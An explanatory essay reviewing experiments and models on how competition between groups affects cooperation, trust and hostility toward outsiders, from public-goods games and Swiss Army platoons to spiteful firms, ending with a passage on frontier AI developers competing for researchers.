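In a laboratory, experimenters can give every group the same task, randomly choose which groups face a rival, and later remove the rival. Members of competing groups usually cooperate much more than members of groups without a rival. But competition changes which choice pays best, so greater cooperation alone doesn't show that people have adopted a more cooperative norm.

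### Pairs that compete for their own pot

For their 2018 article, Francois and colleagues ran an experiment in Paris with 220 people, most of them students. They used the two-player game in which each person has 10 euros and the pot grows by half. Participants played 19 rounds, each time with a new anonymous partner, and one randomly chosen round determined their pay. (Two of the 11 sessions had only 10 rounds.)

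In six sessions, 120 people played the ordinary game. In the other five, 100 people played a competitive version in which each pair faced another pair. A pair received its pot only if it put in at least as much as its rival. Otherwise, its members kept only the money they had held back.

Without competition, the median contribution started at about 2 euros and fell to well below 1 euro. With competition, it started just under 5 euros, rose above 6 within a few rounds and stayed there until the last round. Over the last ten rounds, the average contribution was about 2 euros without competition and 5.90 euros with it.

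Players can make such generous contributions for entirely selfish reasons. Suppose all four players give 10 euros. Each pair has a pot of 30, the pairs tie, and everyone gets 15. If one player gives less, her pair contributes less than the other and loses its pot. She then ends up with at most 10 euros, by giving nothing, which is 5 less than if she had given all 10.

The same reasoning works for any amount *x* that all four players give. Each player ends up with 10 + *x*/2, while a player who gives less gets at most 10. Giving more than *x* doesn't help either, because the pair gets its pot anyway and each extra euro returns only 75 cents to the giver. Every equal contribution is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only her own choice. Giving nothing is one of these equilibria, as it is in the ordinary game, so competition makes high contributions possible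 but doesn't guarantee them.

A selfish player may even give more to make up for a partner who gives little. Suppose the rival pair gives 12 euros in total and her partner gives 4. If she gives 8, she keeps 2 and receives half of a pot of 18, for a total of 11 euros. If she gives nothing, she ends up with 10.

Francois and colleagues doubt that many participants worked out these equilibria, since most had no training in game theory. But participants didn't need that training to notice that pairs who gave too little lost their pot.

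More cooperation also didn't necessarily make the players richer. If one pair gives 14 and its rival gives 10, the losing pair's pot disappears and the four players earn 9.25 on average, less than the 10 each would have had if nobody had given anything. Something similar can happen when two firms put great effort into winning the same contract.

### Trust after the game

After the last round, participants rated from 0 to 10 whether most people can be trusted. The economists counted a rating of 5 or more as trusting. According to the text of a draft, 67% of the people who had competed were trusting, compared with 51% of the others. The table in the supplement shows a smaller gap of 12.2 points, with 50.8% of the people who had not competed counted as trusting. Adjusting for age, education, sex and marital status raises the gap to 14.6 points.

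The result is more convincing with the adjustment. People in the same session influence each other, so the experiment has 11 independent observations rather than 220. There are 462 ways to choose which five of the 11 sessions to label competitive. About 10% of these labelings would produce a gap larger than the unadjusted one, but fewer than 2% would produce a gap larger than the adjusted one. The effect on trust is therefore much less certain than the effect on contributions, which is large by any method.

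Other checks support the result. Competition moved many answers from between 2 and 4 to between 7 and 9, so the finding doesn't depend on the cutoff the economists chose. Answers to five other questions, including whether hard work pays off and whether people want to make their parents proud, did not differ significantly.

But the effect is surprisingly large. A gain of 12 to 15 points after one session is about as much as Henrich attributes to a decade of competition following the bank reforms. If a short game with strangers can change people's answers this much, the trust question must partly measure their most recent experiences. That makes a real effect of daily working life more plausible, but it also means the effect may fade quickly.

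### What participants learned from their rivals

Francois and colleagues think competition raised trust by showing people that others were more cooperative than they had expected. About half of the participants in the competitive game gave more as the rounds went on, while about 70% of those in the ordinary game gave less. The people who increased their contributions were the most trusting at the end. Those who happened to meet generous partners early on tended to give more later.

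Generous partners also make a player richer, and she may think well of people simply because she is pleased with her earnings. Comparing partners with rivals can separate this explanation from learning about people, because a generous rival is just as good evidence about human nature as a generous partner but costs the player money. If participants were learning about people, both should have the same effect on their opinion of others.

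Players contributed about 38 cents more for each extra euro that their past partners had given on average, and the figure for past rivals was the same. In the ordinary game, the economists assigned each pair an imaginary rival that the players never saw, and these rivals had no clear effect, as one would expect.

The draft says that rivals' generosity raised trust as much as partners' generosity did. However, the supplement's comparison of partners with rivals covers only contributions, not trust. In the competitive game, a player who sees other pairs give 14 learns roughly how much her own pair must give to keep its pot next time. She would then give more whether or not she had come to trust people more.

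A better test would show participants how much people in another session had given, without letting this affect their own game, and then ask the trust question. If trust rose, participants would have learned something about people in general.

Strong evidence supports the general idea that people's beliefs about others affect whether they cooperate. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports a two-player experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries. About two-thirds of participants cooperated, and participants' beliefs about other people's cooperation significantly affected their decisions. Competition could therefore change behavior by changing what people expect of each other, even if it makes nobody kinder.

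Partners in the Paris experiment were anonymous and changed every round, so loyalty to one's group is unlikely to explain the results. This supports the economists' argument that participants learned about people in general. But it also makes the experiment a poor model of a firm, where people work with the same colleagues for years and may come to trust them without trusting anyone else.

### How strong the competition must be

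In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, Mikael Puurtinen and Tapio Mappes had 192 Finnish students play a game in groups of four, with new groups every round. Each student had 20 units of money per round, and the experimenters doubled whatever the group put in its pot. In the competitive version, they paired the groups, and the group with lower total earnings paid the other twice the difference.

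A student who gives one unit to her group gets half a unit back when there is no competition. Competition earns her another half unit because her gift improves her group's result against its rival, so giving costs her nothing. Her gift then raises each teammate's earnings by one unit and lowers each rival's by half a unit.

A purely selfish student would have no reason to prefer one contribution to another. Average earnings over ten rounds were 333 units with competition and 251 without. Since payments between groups cancel out, students must have given about 67% of their money with competition and 25% without. Most people apparently helped their team when it cost them nothing. They may have wanted to help their teammates, to win, or to make the other group lose, but we can't tell which from their contributions alone.

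When their groups competed, students also reported more anger at teammates who gave less than they did, by 14 points on a 100-point scale, and slightly more guilt about earning more than their teammates. This is some evidence of a stronger norm, because anger was useless in groups that dissolved after each round. But the students described their feelings only after playing both versions. They had also given more when competing, so they had more reason to resent free-riders.

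In most contests, a group can win only if another loses. Reuben and Tyran (2008), in *Everyone is a Winner*, tested a contest that all groups could win. Their 150 participants played ten ordinary rounds and then ten in which five groups competed. Groups that tied for the highest contribution all kept their full earnings. In one version, the other groups each lost half their earnings. In another, they lost between 5% and 20%, depending on their rank.

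In both versions, each member of a three-person group had 20 units, and every unit given to the group returned half a unit to each member. If everyone gives everything, each person earns 30. Someone who gives nothing while her two teammates give everything would earn 40 before the penalty, but her group would drop to last place. A 50% penalty would leave her with 20, less than the 30 she would earn by cooperating, while a 20% penalty would leave her with 32, slightly more.

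Participants gave 87% of their money under the harsh penalty and 69% under the mild one. Contributions also fell over time under the mild penalty but not under the harsh one. A third version, with groups of four, reduced the earnings of the last group by 80% and produced contributions of 92%. This table shows how much of their money participants gave on average in the experiments so far, together with the elimination experiment by Eckel and colleagues:

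| Rule of the competition | Group size | Without competition | With competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair that gives less loses its pot | 2 | 20% | 59% |
| The poorer group pays the richer one | 4 | 25% | 67% |
| Groups below first place lose 5% to 20% of earnings | 3 | 50% | 69% |
| Groups below first place lose half their earnings | 3 | 44% | 87% |
| Groups below first place lose 20% to 80% of earnings | 4 | 32% | 92% |
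| The lowest-earning third of groups must stop playing | 4 | 35% | 92% |

(The figures for pairs are for the last ten rounds.)

The designs differ too much for an exact comparison, but competition raised contributions in all of them. Reuben and Tyran cite earlier experiments with the same result, including one by Nalbantian and Schotter (1997). They also cite later studies in which the gains from competition were small or absent when the game was repeated. They think competition helps mainly when full cooperation is an equilibrium, as it is under their two harsher penalties.

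If this holds for firms, a little more competition may do little to increase cooperation where people still gain by free-riding. The closure model has a similar threshold, although in the experiments some cooperation remains even when people would gain by free-riding.

People also seem to like such contests. In *Competition, Cooperation and Collective Choice*, Markussen, Reuben and Tyran let participants vote on whether their groups should compete. Participants almost always adopted competition when the majority decided. When the likely losers had a veto, they often blocked it, and the participants as a whole missed out on substantial gains.

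### A target can replace the rival

Competition between groups usually gives a group both a rival and a contribution threshold above which it gets something extra. Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, separated the two in four online studies with 2,828 participants.

People played once, in groups of ten. Each person had 30 cents, and the experimenters doubled whatever the group gave and divided it equally among its members. In the competitive version, members of the group that gave more received another 10 cents each. In a second version, members received the 10 cents if their group gave more than another group had given earlier, and the result did not affect the earlier group's pay.

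Participants gave 52% of their money in the ordinary game, 65% when they competed, and 70% when they only had to beat the earlier group's total. The last two figures are too close to tell apart. The second study added a version with no other group, in which the target was a random number, usually around 200 of the possible 300 cents. Contributions were 71% in this version, 72% with real competition, and 54% in the ordinary game.

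Jordan and colleagues also checked whether people had just responded to hearing the number 200. In the third study, they told people in the ordinary game that groups typically gave 200 cents, but these people still gave less than those who could win a prize. The fourth study replaced the money with a symbolic prize, and the pattern was the same.

The researchers conclude that such contests are not evidence that competition between groups plays a special role, and that they do not help determine whether group selection shaped human evolution. This also weakens the case for cultural group selection among firms. If a team works just as well to reach a target as to beat a rival, its response to the rival doesn't show that selection has prepared people to cooperate against other groups.

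The reason the target worked is less clear. The researchers point out that a threshold can make contributing worthwhile for a selfish person, because her contribution may decide whether the group gets the prize. But someone who gives all 30 cents gets only 6 back from the pot, so she loses 24 cents for a prize worth 10, even if her gift is certain to decide the outcome. A selfish person might sensibly give 5 cents, at a cost of 4, if this raised the chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points.

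A symbolic prize had a similar effect, so many people probably wanted their group to succeed regardless of what they were paid. A shared goal may therefore matter as much as the money, which would be consistent with Dutch shops raising their sales in contests without a cash prize.

These results suggest that a demanding owner, lender or customer could encourage as much cooperation inside a firm as a competitor could. Holmstrom's solution to free-riding was a target of this kind.

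Competition may still have the advantage that rivals raise the standard for each other, whereas someone has to choose a target and raise it when it becomes too easy. A game with a single decision can't show this advantage. Rivals don't always raise the standard, however, and in the Paris game four players also tie if they all give nothing.

### When the contest ends

A norm should last at least a while after the incentive that produced it is gone. Eckel and colleagues tested this with 168 students in Valencia, who played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each student received 50 units per round, and each unit given brought a return of half a unit. In one condition, the students knew from the start that the lowest-earning third of groups would have to stop after the tenth round. Their members would still receive 50 units in each of the next ten rounds, but could no longer earn more by cooperating.

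Students who faced this threat gave an average of 92% of their money, compared with 35% in the ordinary game. In another condition, groups learned at the end of the ten rounds whether they were in the bottom third, but nobody had to stop. They gave 42%, which was not significantly more than in the ordinary game. Merely expecting to be compared with other groups therefore had little effect, although a single announcement at the end is a weaker comparison than the weekly rankings in the Dutch shops.

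The threat should not have worked on selfish students who expected everyone else to be selfish too, because they would have predicted that nobody would cooperate in the last ten rounds and seen no value in continuing to play. Students who expected others to go on cooperating did have something to lose. The surviving groups later gave 62% on average, which earned each member about 310 units more than she would have received after elimination. Giving everything in the first ten rounds cost a student 250 units. Even a selfish student could therefore have had reason to give a lot if she thought her contributions would probably decide whether her group survived.

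In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, students gave over 80% in each of the first ten rounds, before any group had been eliminated. Selection can't explain these contributions, despite the article's title. The students were adapting to the threat of elimination, like the miners who changed their work practices while their mines were still open.

After the tenth round, the survivors played the ordinary game with the same teammates and no threat. Their contributions fell steadily from 85% to 28% by the last round, when they no longer differed significantly from those of students in the other conditions. A history of successful cooperation kept contributions high for several rounds but did not create a norm that could last without the threat, even though the least successful groups had been eliminated.

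This may not matter for a firm that always has competitors. The groups also knew when the game would end, and contributions in such games usually fall as the end approaches. But the result counts against the idea that competition makes people more cooperative in settings without competition.

Francois and colleagues asked about trust right after their game, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether such brief exposure to competition has permanent effects. In their German data, people who moved to less competitive industries became less trusting, as expected if trust depends on continued exposure to competition.

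None of these experiments lets successful groups grow, take in newcomers or found new groups, so norms can't spread in the way that cultural group selection requires. An experiment could, for instance, let the highest-earning groups recruit members from groups that fail, then measure whether the recruits adopt their new group's habits and keep them after the competition ends.

### When individuals compete

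Eckel and colleagues also ran a version in which the lowest-earning third of individuals, rather than groups, had to stop. Contributing in this version lowered a player's earnings relative to her teammates' and made her more likely to be eliminated. Students gave 36%, almost the same as in the ordinary game. Fear of elimination therefore raised contributions only when teammates would survive or be eliminated together. A firm that regularly dismisses its lowest-ranked workers creates the individual kind of threat.

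Competition between individuals can also make people less trustworthy, as it did among the classmates in the small study by Liu and colleagues. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that offered tournament rewards separately to the senders and receivers of money in a trust game. Competition made receivers less trustworthy, though it could make senders more trusting.

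However, the effect of competition depends on what people must do to win. Wang and colleagues had two people each promise a sender how much money they would return. In one version, the computer chose between them at random. In the other, the sender chose, and the person who was not chosen earned nothing. When the two competed to be chosen, senders sent more money and got more back. The effect was strongest when promises were binding, but binding promises without competition did not significantly increase the amounts sent.

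Competition for partners may work the same way inside firms. People have a reason to be helpful if they want colleagues to choose them as teammates, but may have a reason not to be if they want to earn more than those colleagues. The fruit pickers in the British experiment also chose their teammates, but when the farm ranked the teams, they gave more weight to speed than to friendship.

Competition may even distort how similar people think they are to one another. Hagenbach and Kranton (2023, *Competition, Cooperation, and Motivated Social Perceptions*) found that people who competed for pay reported sharing fewer traits with their counterparts than people in a cooperative setting did, even though they earned money for reporting the number correctly. Competition had no significant effect when the task was to compare descriptions of natural scenes, so it did not simply make people careless.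 If people see their rivals as less like themselves, a rival's good behavior may also do less to raise their opinion of people in general.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) report the largest test of how competition affects morals in *Competition and moral behavior*. They invited research teams to design online experiments, selected designs at random, and ran 45 of them with 18,123 participants. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and could win a bonus by claiming more than someone else. In another, people competed at a task with sliders and then decided how much money to give to charity. In the designs the article describes in detail, individuals rather than groups compete.

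On average, competition made people behave slightly worse, by about 0.085 standard deviations. If behavior follows a bell curve, the average person in the competitive condition behaved worse than about 53% of people in the other condition, where 50% would mean no difference. The half of the designs that other research teams had rated more highly showed no clear effect. The effect of competition did not clearly differ between designs in which bad behavior made winning more likely and designs in which it did not affect who won, although the study had limited power to detect a difference.

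Results also varied between designs far more than chance would explain. Four designs produced strong evidence that competition makes people behave worse, and one produced equally strong evidence that it makes them behave better. Huber and colleagues calculate that an experiment using one randomly chosen design could plausibly show anything from a fall of 0.48 standard deviations to a rise of 0.31.

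This is a good reason not to rely too much on any single experiment. Several research teams, using different rules and participants, have found that people contribute more when their groups compete, but the finding that competition also raises trust in most people rests on the Paris experiment.

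## Why competing groups may turn on outsiders: models and experiments

The Finnish experiment with competing groups could not show whether students gave to help their teammates or to hurt the rival group. People who only want their own group to do well will leave outsiders alone when they can, while hostile people will pay to harm them.

### How altruism and hostility could spread together

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, show how helping one's own group and hostility to other groups could each help the other survive natural selection. They call the combination parochial altruism. Either trait would be expected to die out by itself, because helping the group puts the individual at a disadvantage and hostile people miss out on trade and alliances.

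In the model, people inherit two traits, which make them either altruistic or selfish and either hostile or tolerant towards other groups. An altruist gives up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02, which her group of 26 shares equally, so she gets back less than 0.001. A tolerant person gains when her group deals peacefully with another. If everyone in the other group is tolerant too, she gains 0.026, more than she would get from living in a group of only altruists.

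Each generation goes through these steps:

1. Groups meet in pairs. The more tolerant people they contain, the more likely the meeting is to be peaceful. If 90% of both groups are tolerant, it turns hostile with a probability of 19%, and if half are, with a probability of 75%.
2. A hostile meeting may lead to war. Only hostile altruists fight, because selfish people won't risk their lives for the group. The probability of war equals the gap between the two groups' shares of fighters, so evenly matched groups avoid it.
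3. If war breaks out, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. Suppose that fighters make up 50% of one group and 30% of the other. The stronger group then wins with a probability of 60%, and otherwise the war ends in a draw.
4. If the stronger group wins, many of the losers die, including people who didn't fight. With a gap of 20 points, half of those still alive are killed, and the winners' children take their places.
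5. People who did better have more children, and a quarter of each group then moves elsewhere.

Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders can spread alone. Tolerant altruists make sacrifices for benefits that free-riders share, and their groups rarely fight, so their altruism wins them no territory. People who are hostile but selfish lose the gains from trade and don't fight either. People with both traits start wars and win them, mostly against groups with fewer fighters. A fighter would expect to leave more children if she became tolerant or selfish, even allowing for the greater risk that her group would lose, but fighters spread because the groups that win wars replace the groups that lose them.

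In *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) started their simulation with everyone tolerant and selfish, let mutations introduce the other types, and ran it for 50,000 generations. The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings were hostile, compared with two-thirds and three-quarters in the warlike state. A switch from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. War killed 3.6% of the warlike population per generation, less than a third of what archaeological and ethnographic evidence suggests for early humans, so the result doesn't depend on an implausible amount of violence.

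Choi and Bowles acknowledge that they have not shown that genes for such behavior exist. They also say that drawing conclusions about people today would require adding cultural learning to the model, because teaching can easily redirect or override hostility.

Another obstacle to applying the model to firms is that its groups can expand only by conquest, however well their members cooperate. Choi and Bowles left out peaceful expansion to make the role of war clearer, but this means that altruists need somebody to start a war. A cooperative firm can take its rivals' customers by making a better product, without anyone being hostile. Jordan and colleagues mention other models that are closer to a market, in which successful groups divide and eliminate others without anyone deciding to fight.

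The simulation also produced fewer parochial altruists when losing groups suffered fewer deaths, when groups were larger and when more people moved between them. A bankrupt firm's workers survive, and many firms replace a quarter of their staff within a year or two, which takes the groups in the model a generation. Selection for parochial altruism is therefore probably weak among firms, except in markets where they can win only by damaging each other.

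### Selection for relative profit

Even in an ordinary market, a firm may gain from its rivals' losses if its survival depends on doing better than they do. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that competition doesn't generally leave only the firms that maximise their profits, as long as firms have market power, meaning they are large enough to affect the price. Economists have often assumed that it does. A firm with market power can behave in a way Schaffer calls spiteful, giving up some profit in a way that costs its competitors even more. The firm is then less likely to survive than if it had maximised its profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

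Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus the number of units they sell between them. If each sells 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing its own sales, since selling 3 or 5 would bring in only 15. But if firm A sells 5, the price falls to 3 and firm B earns only 12. A has lost 1 and B has lost 4, so A is ahead.

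| A sells | B sells | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both firms get the same price, so whichever sells more earns more as long as the price is above zero. The race ends when each sells 6 and neither makes any profit. If one then cut its sales to 5, it would earn 5, but its rival would earn 6.

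Spite of this kind makes less difference when there are more firms. If *n* firms each maximise their own profit, each sells 12/(*n* + 1) units, and the price is 12/(*n* + 1) as well. If they compete for relative profit, the price falls to zero and total sales reach 12, whatever the number of firms. As the next table shows, ordinary competition gets closer to that result as firms are added:

| Number of firms | Price with ordinary competition | Profit per firm | Total sales |
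|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Two firms competing for relative profit sell 50% more than two ordinary competitors would, but eleven sell only 9% more.

Customers benefit from this behavior. When A raises its sales from 4 to 5, the two firms together lose 5, but customers gain 8.5, measured by the increase in the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay.

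Sabotage can leave both firms with the same profits as extra production by A, but it harms customers. Suppose that A still sells 4 units but spends 9 on destroying half of B's stock. Total sales fall to 6 and the price rises to 6. A takes in 24 and keeps 15, while B earns 12. These are the same profits as when A sold 5 units, but this time customers lose 14. If the sabotage cost less than 8, A would earn more than it did at the start, so even a firm that cared only about its own profit would do it.

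Managers can end up competing for relative profit without wishing anyone harm. If every firm copies whichever one earned the most profit last time, they all copy the one that sold the most, and the market drifts towards zero profit. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2008) found in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that this result is fragile in theory. If one firm has slightly lower fixed costs, it can sell a little less and still be the most profitable, so the others copy the reduction, and almost any outcome is possible.

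Apesteguia and colleagues then tested the theory on students in London, who played in markets of three firms for 60 rounds. The students saw what their rivals sold and earned, but the researchers didn't tell them how sales determined earnings. The students chose the zero-profit quantity most often, and profits were about 40% lower than ordinary competition would have produced. Contrary to the theory, giving one firm a cost advantage made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the students may have been trying to out-earn each other, but they can't distinguish this from imitation.

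The price war may not last, however. In *From imitation to collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015) ran a similar game for 1,200 rounds. The firms were competing fiercely within the first 50 rounds, but after about 100 they began to sell less, and eventually they colluded. Real firms may also learn to collude if they survive long enough. Selection for relative profit should therefore matter most where firms fail quickly, or where a temporary lead becomes permanent.

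### Rival platoons in the Swiss Army

Schaffer's firms harm each other because it helps them survive, but people may also harm a rival group when they have nothing to gain from it. *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment* (Goette, Huffman and colleagues, 2010) looked for this among 525 officers on a four-week training course in the Swiss Army. The army had assigned the officers to platoons at random. They spent nearly the whole day with their platoon and chose to spend much of their free time with it too, although most of them knew people in other platoons. The experiments took place in the third week.

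In the first experiment, two officers each had 20 points, worth 5 Swiss francs, and decided whether to keep them or pass them all to the other. Passing the points doubled their value. If both officers passed their points, each ended up with 40. If only one did, he was left with nothing and the other had 60. Each officer knew whether his partner came from his own platoon, but not who the partner was. The money came by post after the course had ended and the platoons had broken up, so nobody could retaliate.

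For 228 officers, there was no competition between platoons. Each of the other 297 could win 20 extra points if his platoon had the highest average earnings in the game. A selfish officer still did better by keeping his points, because he lost 20 by passing them and could never win more than 20 by doing so.

Without the bonus, 69% of officers cooperated with a member of their own platoon and 50% with an outsider, a gap the 2010 paper reports as 18 percentage points. With the bonus, the gap was 36 points because officers cooperated more with their own platoon. They cooperated no less with outsiders, which is surprising because passing points to an outsider helped a rival platoon to win. The size of the increase in the gap is uncertain. If the bonus had no effect on the gap, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, or about 2% after adjusting for how trusting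 the officers were.

The officers also predicted how others would behave. Officers who were competing expected about 6 percentage points less cooperation between platoons than officers who weren't. The difference is only borderline significant, but it is a small sign of suspicion, which the outsiders' behavior didn't justify.

The second experiment gave a less favourable picture of the competing officers, who had so far looked generous towards their own side and harmless to everyone else. Another 244 officers each received 70 points and could spend up to 10 of them on punishing one of the two players. Each point spent took 3 points from that player. The officers decided in advance how to respond to each combination of choices the players might make.

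The averages below follow from the researchers' estimates for cases in which the other player had passed his points. They show how many points officers spent on punishing players from their own platoon and from other platoons:

| | Own platoon, kept his points | Own platoon, passed them | Other platoon, kept his points | Other platoon, passed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | 5.3 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
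| Competition | 2.1 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

Without competition, officers punished selfish players equally, whichever platoon those players belonged to. They punished more if the victim was from their own platoon. With competition, they punished outsiders much more than members of their own platoon, even when the outsiders had cooperated. The average officer then gave up a little over one franc to take about three and a half francs from an outsider who had cooperated. Costly punishment of people who cooperated is called antisocial punishment.

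This punishment could not help the officers' platoon win, because the researchers calculated the bonus from earnings before any punishment. They also wrote on the decision sheet that the bonus depended on the first stage of the game. Some officers may still have misunderstood, but they had to answer questions about the rules before they could start.

The table also shows that hostility was only part of what changed. Officers punished selfish outsiders about as much with competition as without it. The gap in punishment opened mostly because they became lenient towards selfish members of their own platoon. Hostility is clearer in their treatment of cooperative outsiders, whom they punished nearly twice as much with competition. If workers at rival firms behaved like this, they would overlook misconduct by colleagues as well as attack innocent competitors.

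#### Were the two treatments run on the same officers?

Goette and colleagues describe the competition as randomly introduced, but the officers in the two treatments probably attended different courses. *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, published by Goette, Huffman and Meier in 2006, had already reported results for 228 officers without competition, and it didn't mention a competitive treatment. The 2010 paper gives no dates for either treatment.

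If the courses were different, something other than the bonus, such as a dispute between platoons, could have made the second set of officers more hostile. This would not affect the comparisons within each treatment, because the officers could not choose whether they judged an insider or an outsider. It is therefore fairly certain that the competing officers treated outsiders worse than insiders, but less certain that competition was the reason.

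The number of platoons is also small. *The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions* (Goette, Huffman and Meier, 2012) reports an average of 21 soldiers per platoon in the treatment without competition. If platoons in the 2010 paper were that size, it compares about 11 platoons with about 14. Its statistical tests treat every officer as independent, so one or two unusual platoons could have influenced the results more than the tests allow for. Still, the extra punishment of outsiders is large. Among players who kept their points, it was 3.7 points with competition and 0.2 without.

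If the bonus was the cause, its small size is worrying. In an extended abstract, *Competition and Conflict Between Organizational Groups*, Goette, Huffman and colleagues compare it to a "group of the month award". The published version, *Competition Between Organizational Groups* (2012), refers to "cues of competition". If a cue worth 5 francs can make people attack innocent outsiders, staff may become hostile even when the competition between firms isn't life-or-death. But these participants were soldiers, and all those in the treatment without competition were men, so office workers might react less strongly.

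### Love of the in-group and hate of the out-group

An experimenter can separate the wish to help one's own group from the wish to harm another by offering people both at the same price. For example, a player might be able to give a euro in two ways. One adds 50 cents to the earnings of everyone in her group. The other does the same, but also takes 50 cents from everyone in the rival group. A player who only wants to help her teammates has no reason to choose the harmful option, so a player who chooses it wants the other group to lose.

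Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) designed a game to distinguish these motives, which they call "in-group love" and "out-group hate". People helped their own group when they could do so without harming the other one. Goette and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that competition can increase cooperation within groups without making people want to harm outsiders. They note that the cooperation decisions in their own experiment fit the same pattern.

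This may be consistent with the punishment of innocent outsiders, because the officers who punished had different options from the officers who played. A player could help his platoon by cooperating with its members. The officers in the punishing role had no way to help their platoon, and could only keep their money or spend it to harm someone. Many chose to harm someone, which is evidence of real hostility. But the hostility may be weak, and people may act on it mainly when they can't do anything more useful for their own side.

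Goette and colleagues offer another explanation for why officers did not withhold cooperation from outsiders. Keeping one's points expresses dislike poorly because any selfish person would do the same, whereas punishing someone who cooperated expresses it unmistakably.

Other evidence suggests that belonging to a group doesn't by itself make people hostile to outsiders. Choi and Bowles describe an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people punished an ungenerous person more if he came from another language group and had treated a member of their own group badly. They take this as an example of parochial altruism. But Goette and colleagues, citing another article by the same researchers, report no hostility towards outsiders there, only a greater willingness to punish when the victim came from the punisher's own tribe. They also mention Peter Kollock's 1998 study of American college fraternities,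 in which people did punish outsiders vindictively. Those groups had chosen their members, though, so people who dislike outsiders may have been more likely to join.

To test whether friendship within a group matters, Goette and colleagues grouped another 230 trainees by the last digit of their social security numbers. These groups did not compete, and their members had no special ties to each other. People still favored their own group and punished its selfish members less than selfish outsiders. Officers in real platoons, who had spent three weeks together, did not show this leniency until there was competition. Close ties alone therefore don't seem to turn people against outsiders, and may even make people stricter with their own group.

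Neither article includes a treatment in which arbitrary groups competed, so it is unclear whether competition would have had the same effect on groups without close ties. If only close-knit groups react to competition with hostility, the cooperation that competition encourages inside firms could make them more dangerous to their rivals. If any group reacts this way, competition produces hostility whether or not workers cooperate with each other. Herrmann and colleagues (2008), cited in the 2010 paper, found more antisocial punishment in societies with close-knit social networks, where people may see everyone outside their network as a competitor. This points towards the first, more worrying possibility, but societies differ in many other ways that might explain the finding.

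Competition raised trust in the Paris experiment, which seems to contradict the Swiss results. The difference may be that participants in Paris had a new partner every round and belonged to no lasting group, so one round's rival could be the next round's partner, while outsiders in the army stayed outsiders. The Swiss researchers asked their officers whether people in general can be trusted, but in the 2010 paper they used the answers only to adjust other estimates. It would be useful to know whether the competing officers trusted people less.

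### When hostility is likely

Hostility is more likely when a contest has only one winner. Suppose that two equally strong firms compete for a contract worth 100, and that each firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength. If one firm halves the other's strength, its chance rises from 50% to 67%, so the sabotage is worth about 17. If each firm instead earned 50 for meeting its own target, it would gain nothing by harming the other. Jordan and colleagues found that people contribute about as much to reach a target as to beat a rival, so an employer could probably get about the same effort with targets, without giving anyone a reason for sabotage.

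The benefit of sabotage also depends on the number of rivals. If eleven equally strong firms compete for the contract, a firm that halves the strength of one rival raises its own chance only from 9.1% to 9.5%. The sabotage is now worth about 0.4, because the other nine rivals also benefit from the damage. Spite is then a kind of public good for the sabotaged firm's competitors, and each of them would prefer that another firm carry it out.

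Harming a rival can similarly raise a firm's relative profit when it has few rivals. If a firm spends 1 to make its only rival lose 3, it gains 2 relative to that rival. With ten rivals, the same attack lowers their average profit by only 0.3, so the firm loses 0.7 relative to that average.

These calculations apply to managers who attack a rival for an advantage, but they are less useful for predicting resentment among ordinary workers. The Swiss officers spent money to punish members of other platoons even though this could not have improved their own platoon's chances, however many platoons were competing.

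For people like these officers, what they stand to lose by doing harm may matter more. In the experiment, they could spend one point to take three from the victim, who never learned who was responsible, and the punishment broke no rule. Firms that sabotage their competitors risk lawsuits, retaliation and a bad reputation, so their staff may feel just as hostile and do much less about it. But some kinds of harm carry little risk. Goette and colleagues give the example of a company that has two teams develop ideas for the same advertising campaign and rewards only the better one. A team might withhold information that the other needs, although the company would benefit if they shared it. The team would lose nothing by doing this, and it would be hard for anyone to prove.

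It is less clear whether hostility would extend to people who aren't competitors. In the Swiss experiment, every outsider belonged to a platoon that could win the bonus, so the officers may have disliked rivals without feeling any differently about people in general. Researchers could test this by repeating the punishment experiment with some players from platoons ineligible for the bonus.

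## How AI developers treat their staff and their rivals

A frontier AI developer is a company whose AI models are among the most capable. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Meta has its own models. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok and now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, so some news reports call it SpaceXAI. In 2025 and 2026 these five companies hired away each other's researchers, fought in court and insulted each other. Two of them also tested each other's models for safety, and leaders of four publicly agreed that AI development should slow down.

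### Staying and leaving

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer told his own staff that Altman was exaggerating, since only a few senior people could expect so much. Several OpenAI researchers did leave for Meta. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote to those who remained that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home", and promised to review their pay. Two researchers who had joined Meta's new laboratory returned to OpenAI within weeks.

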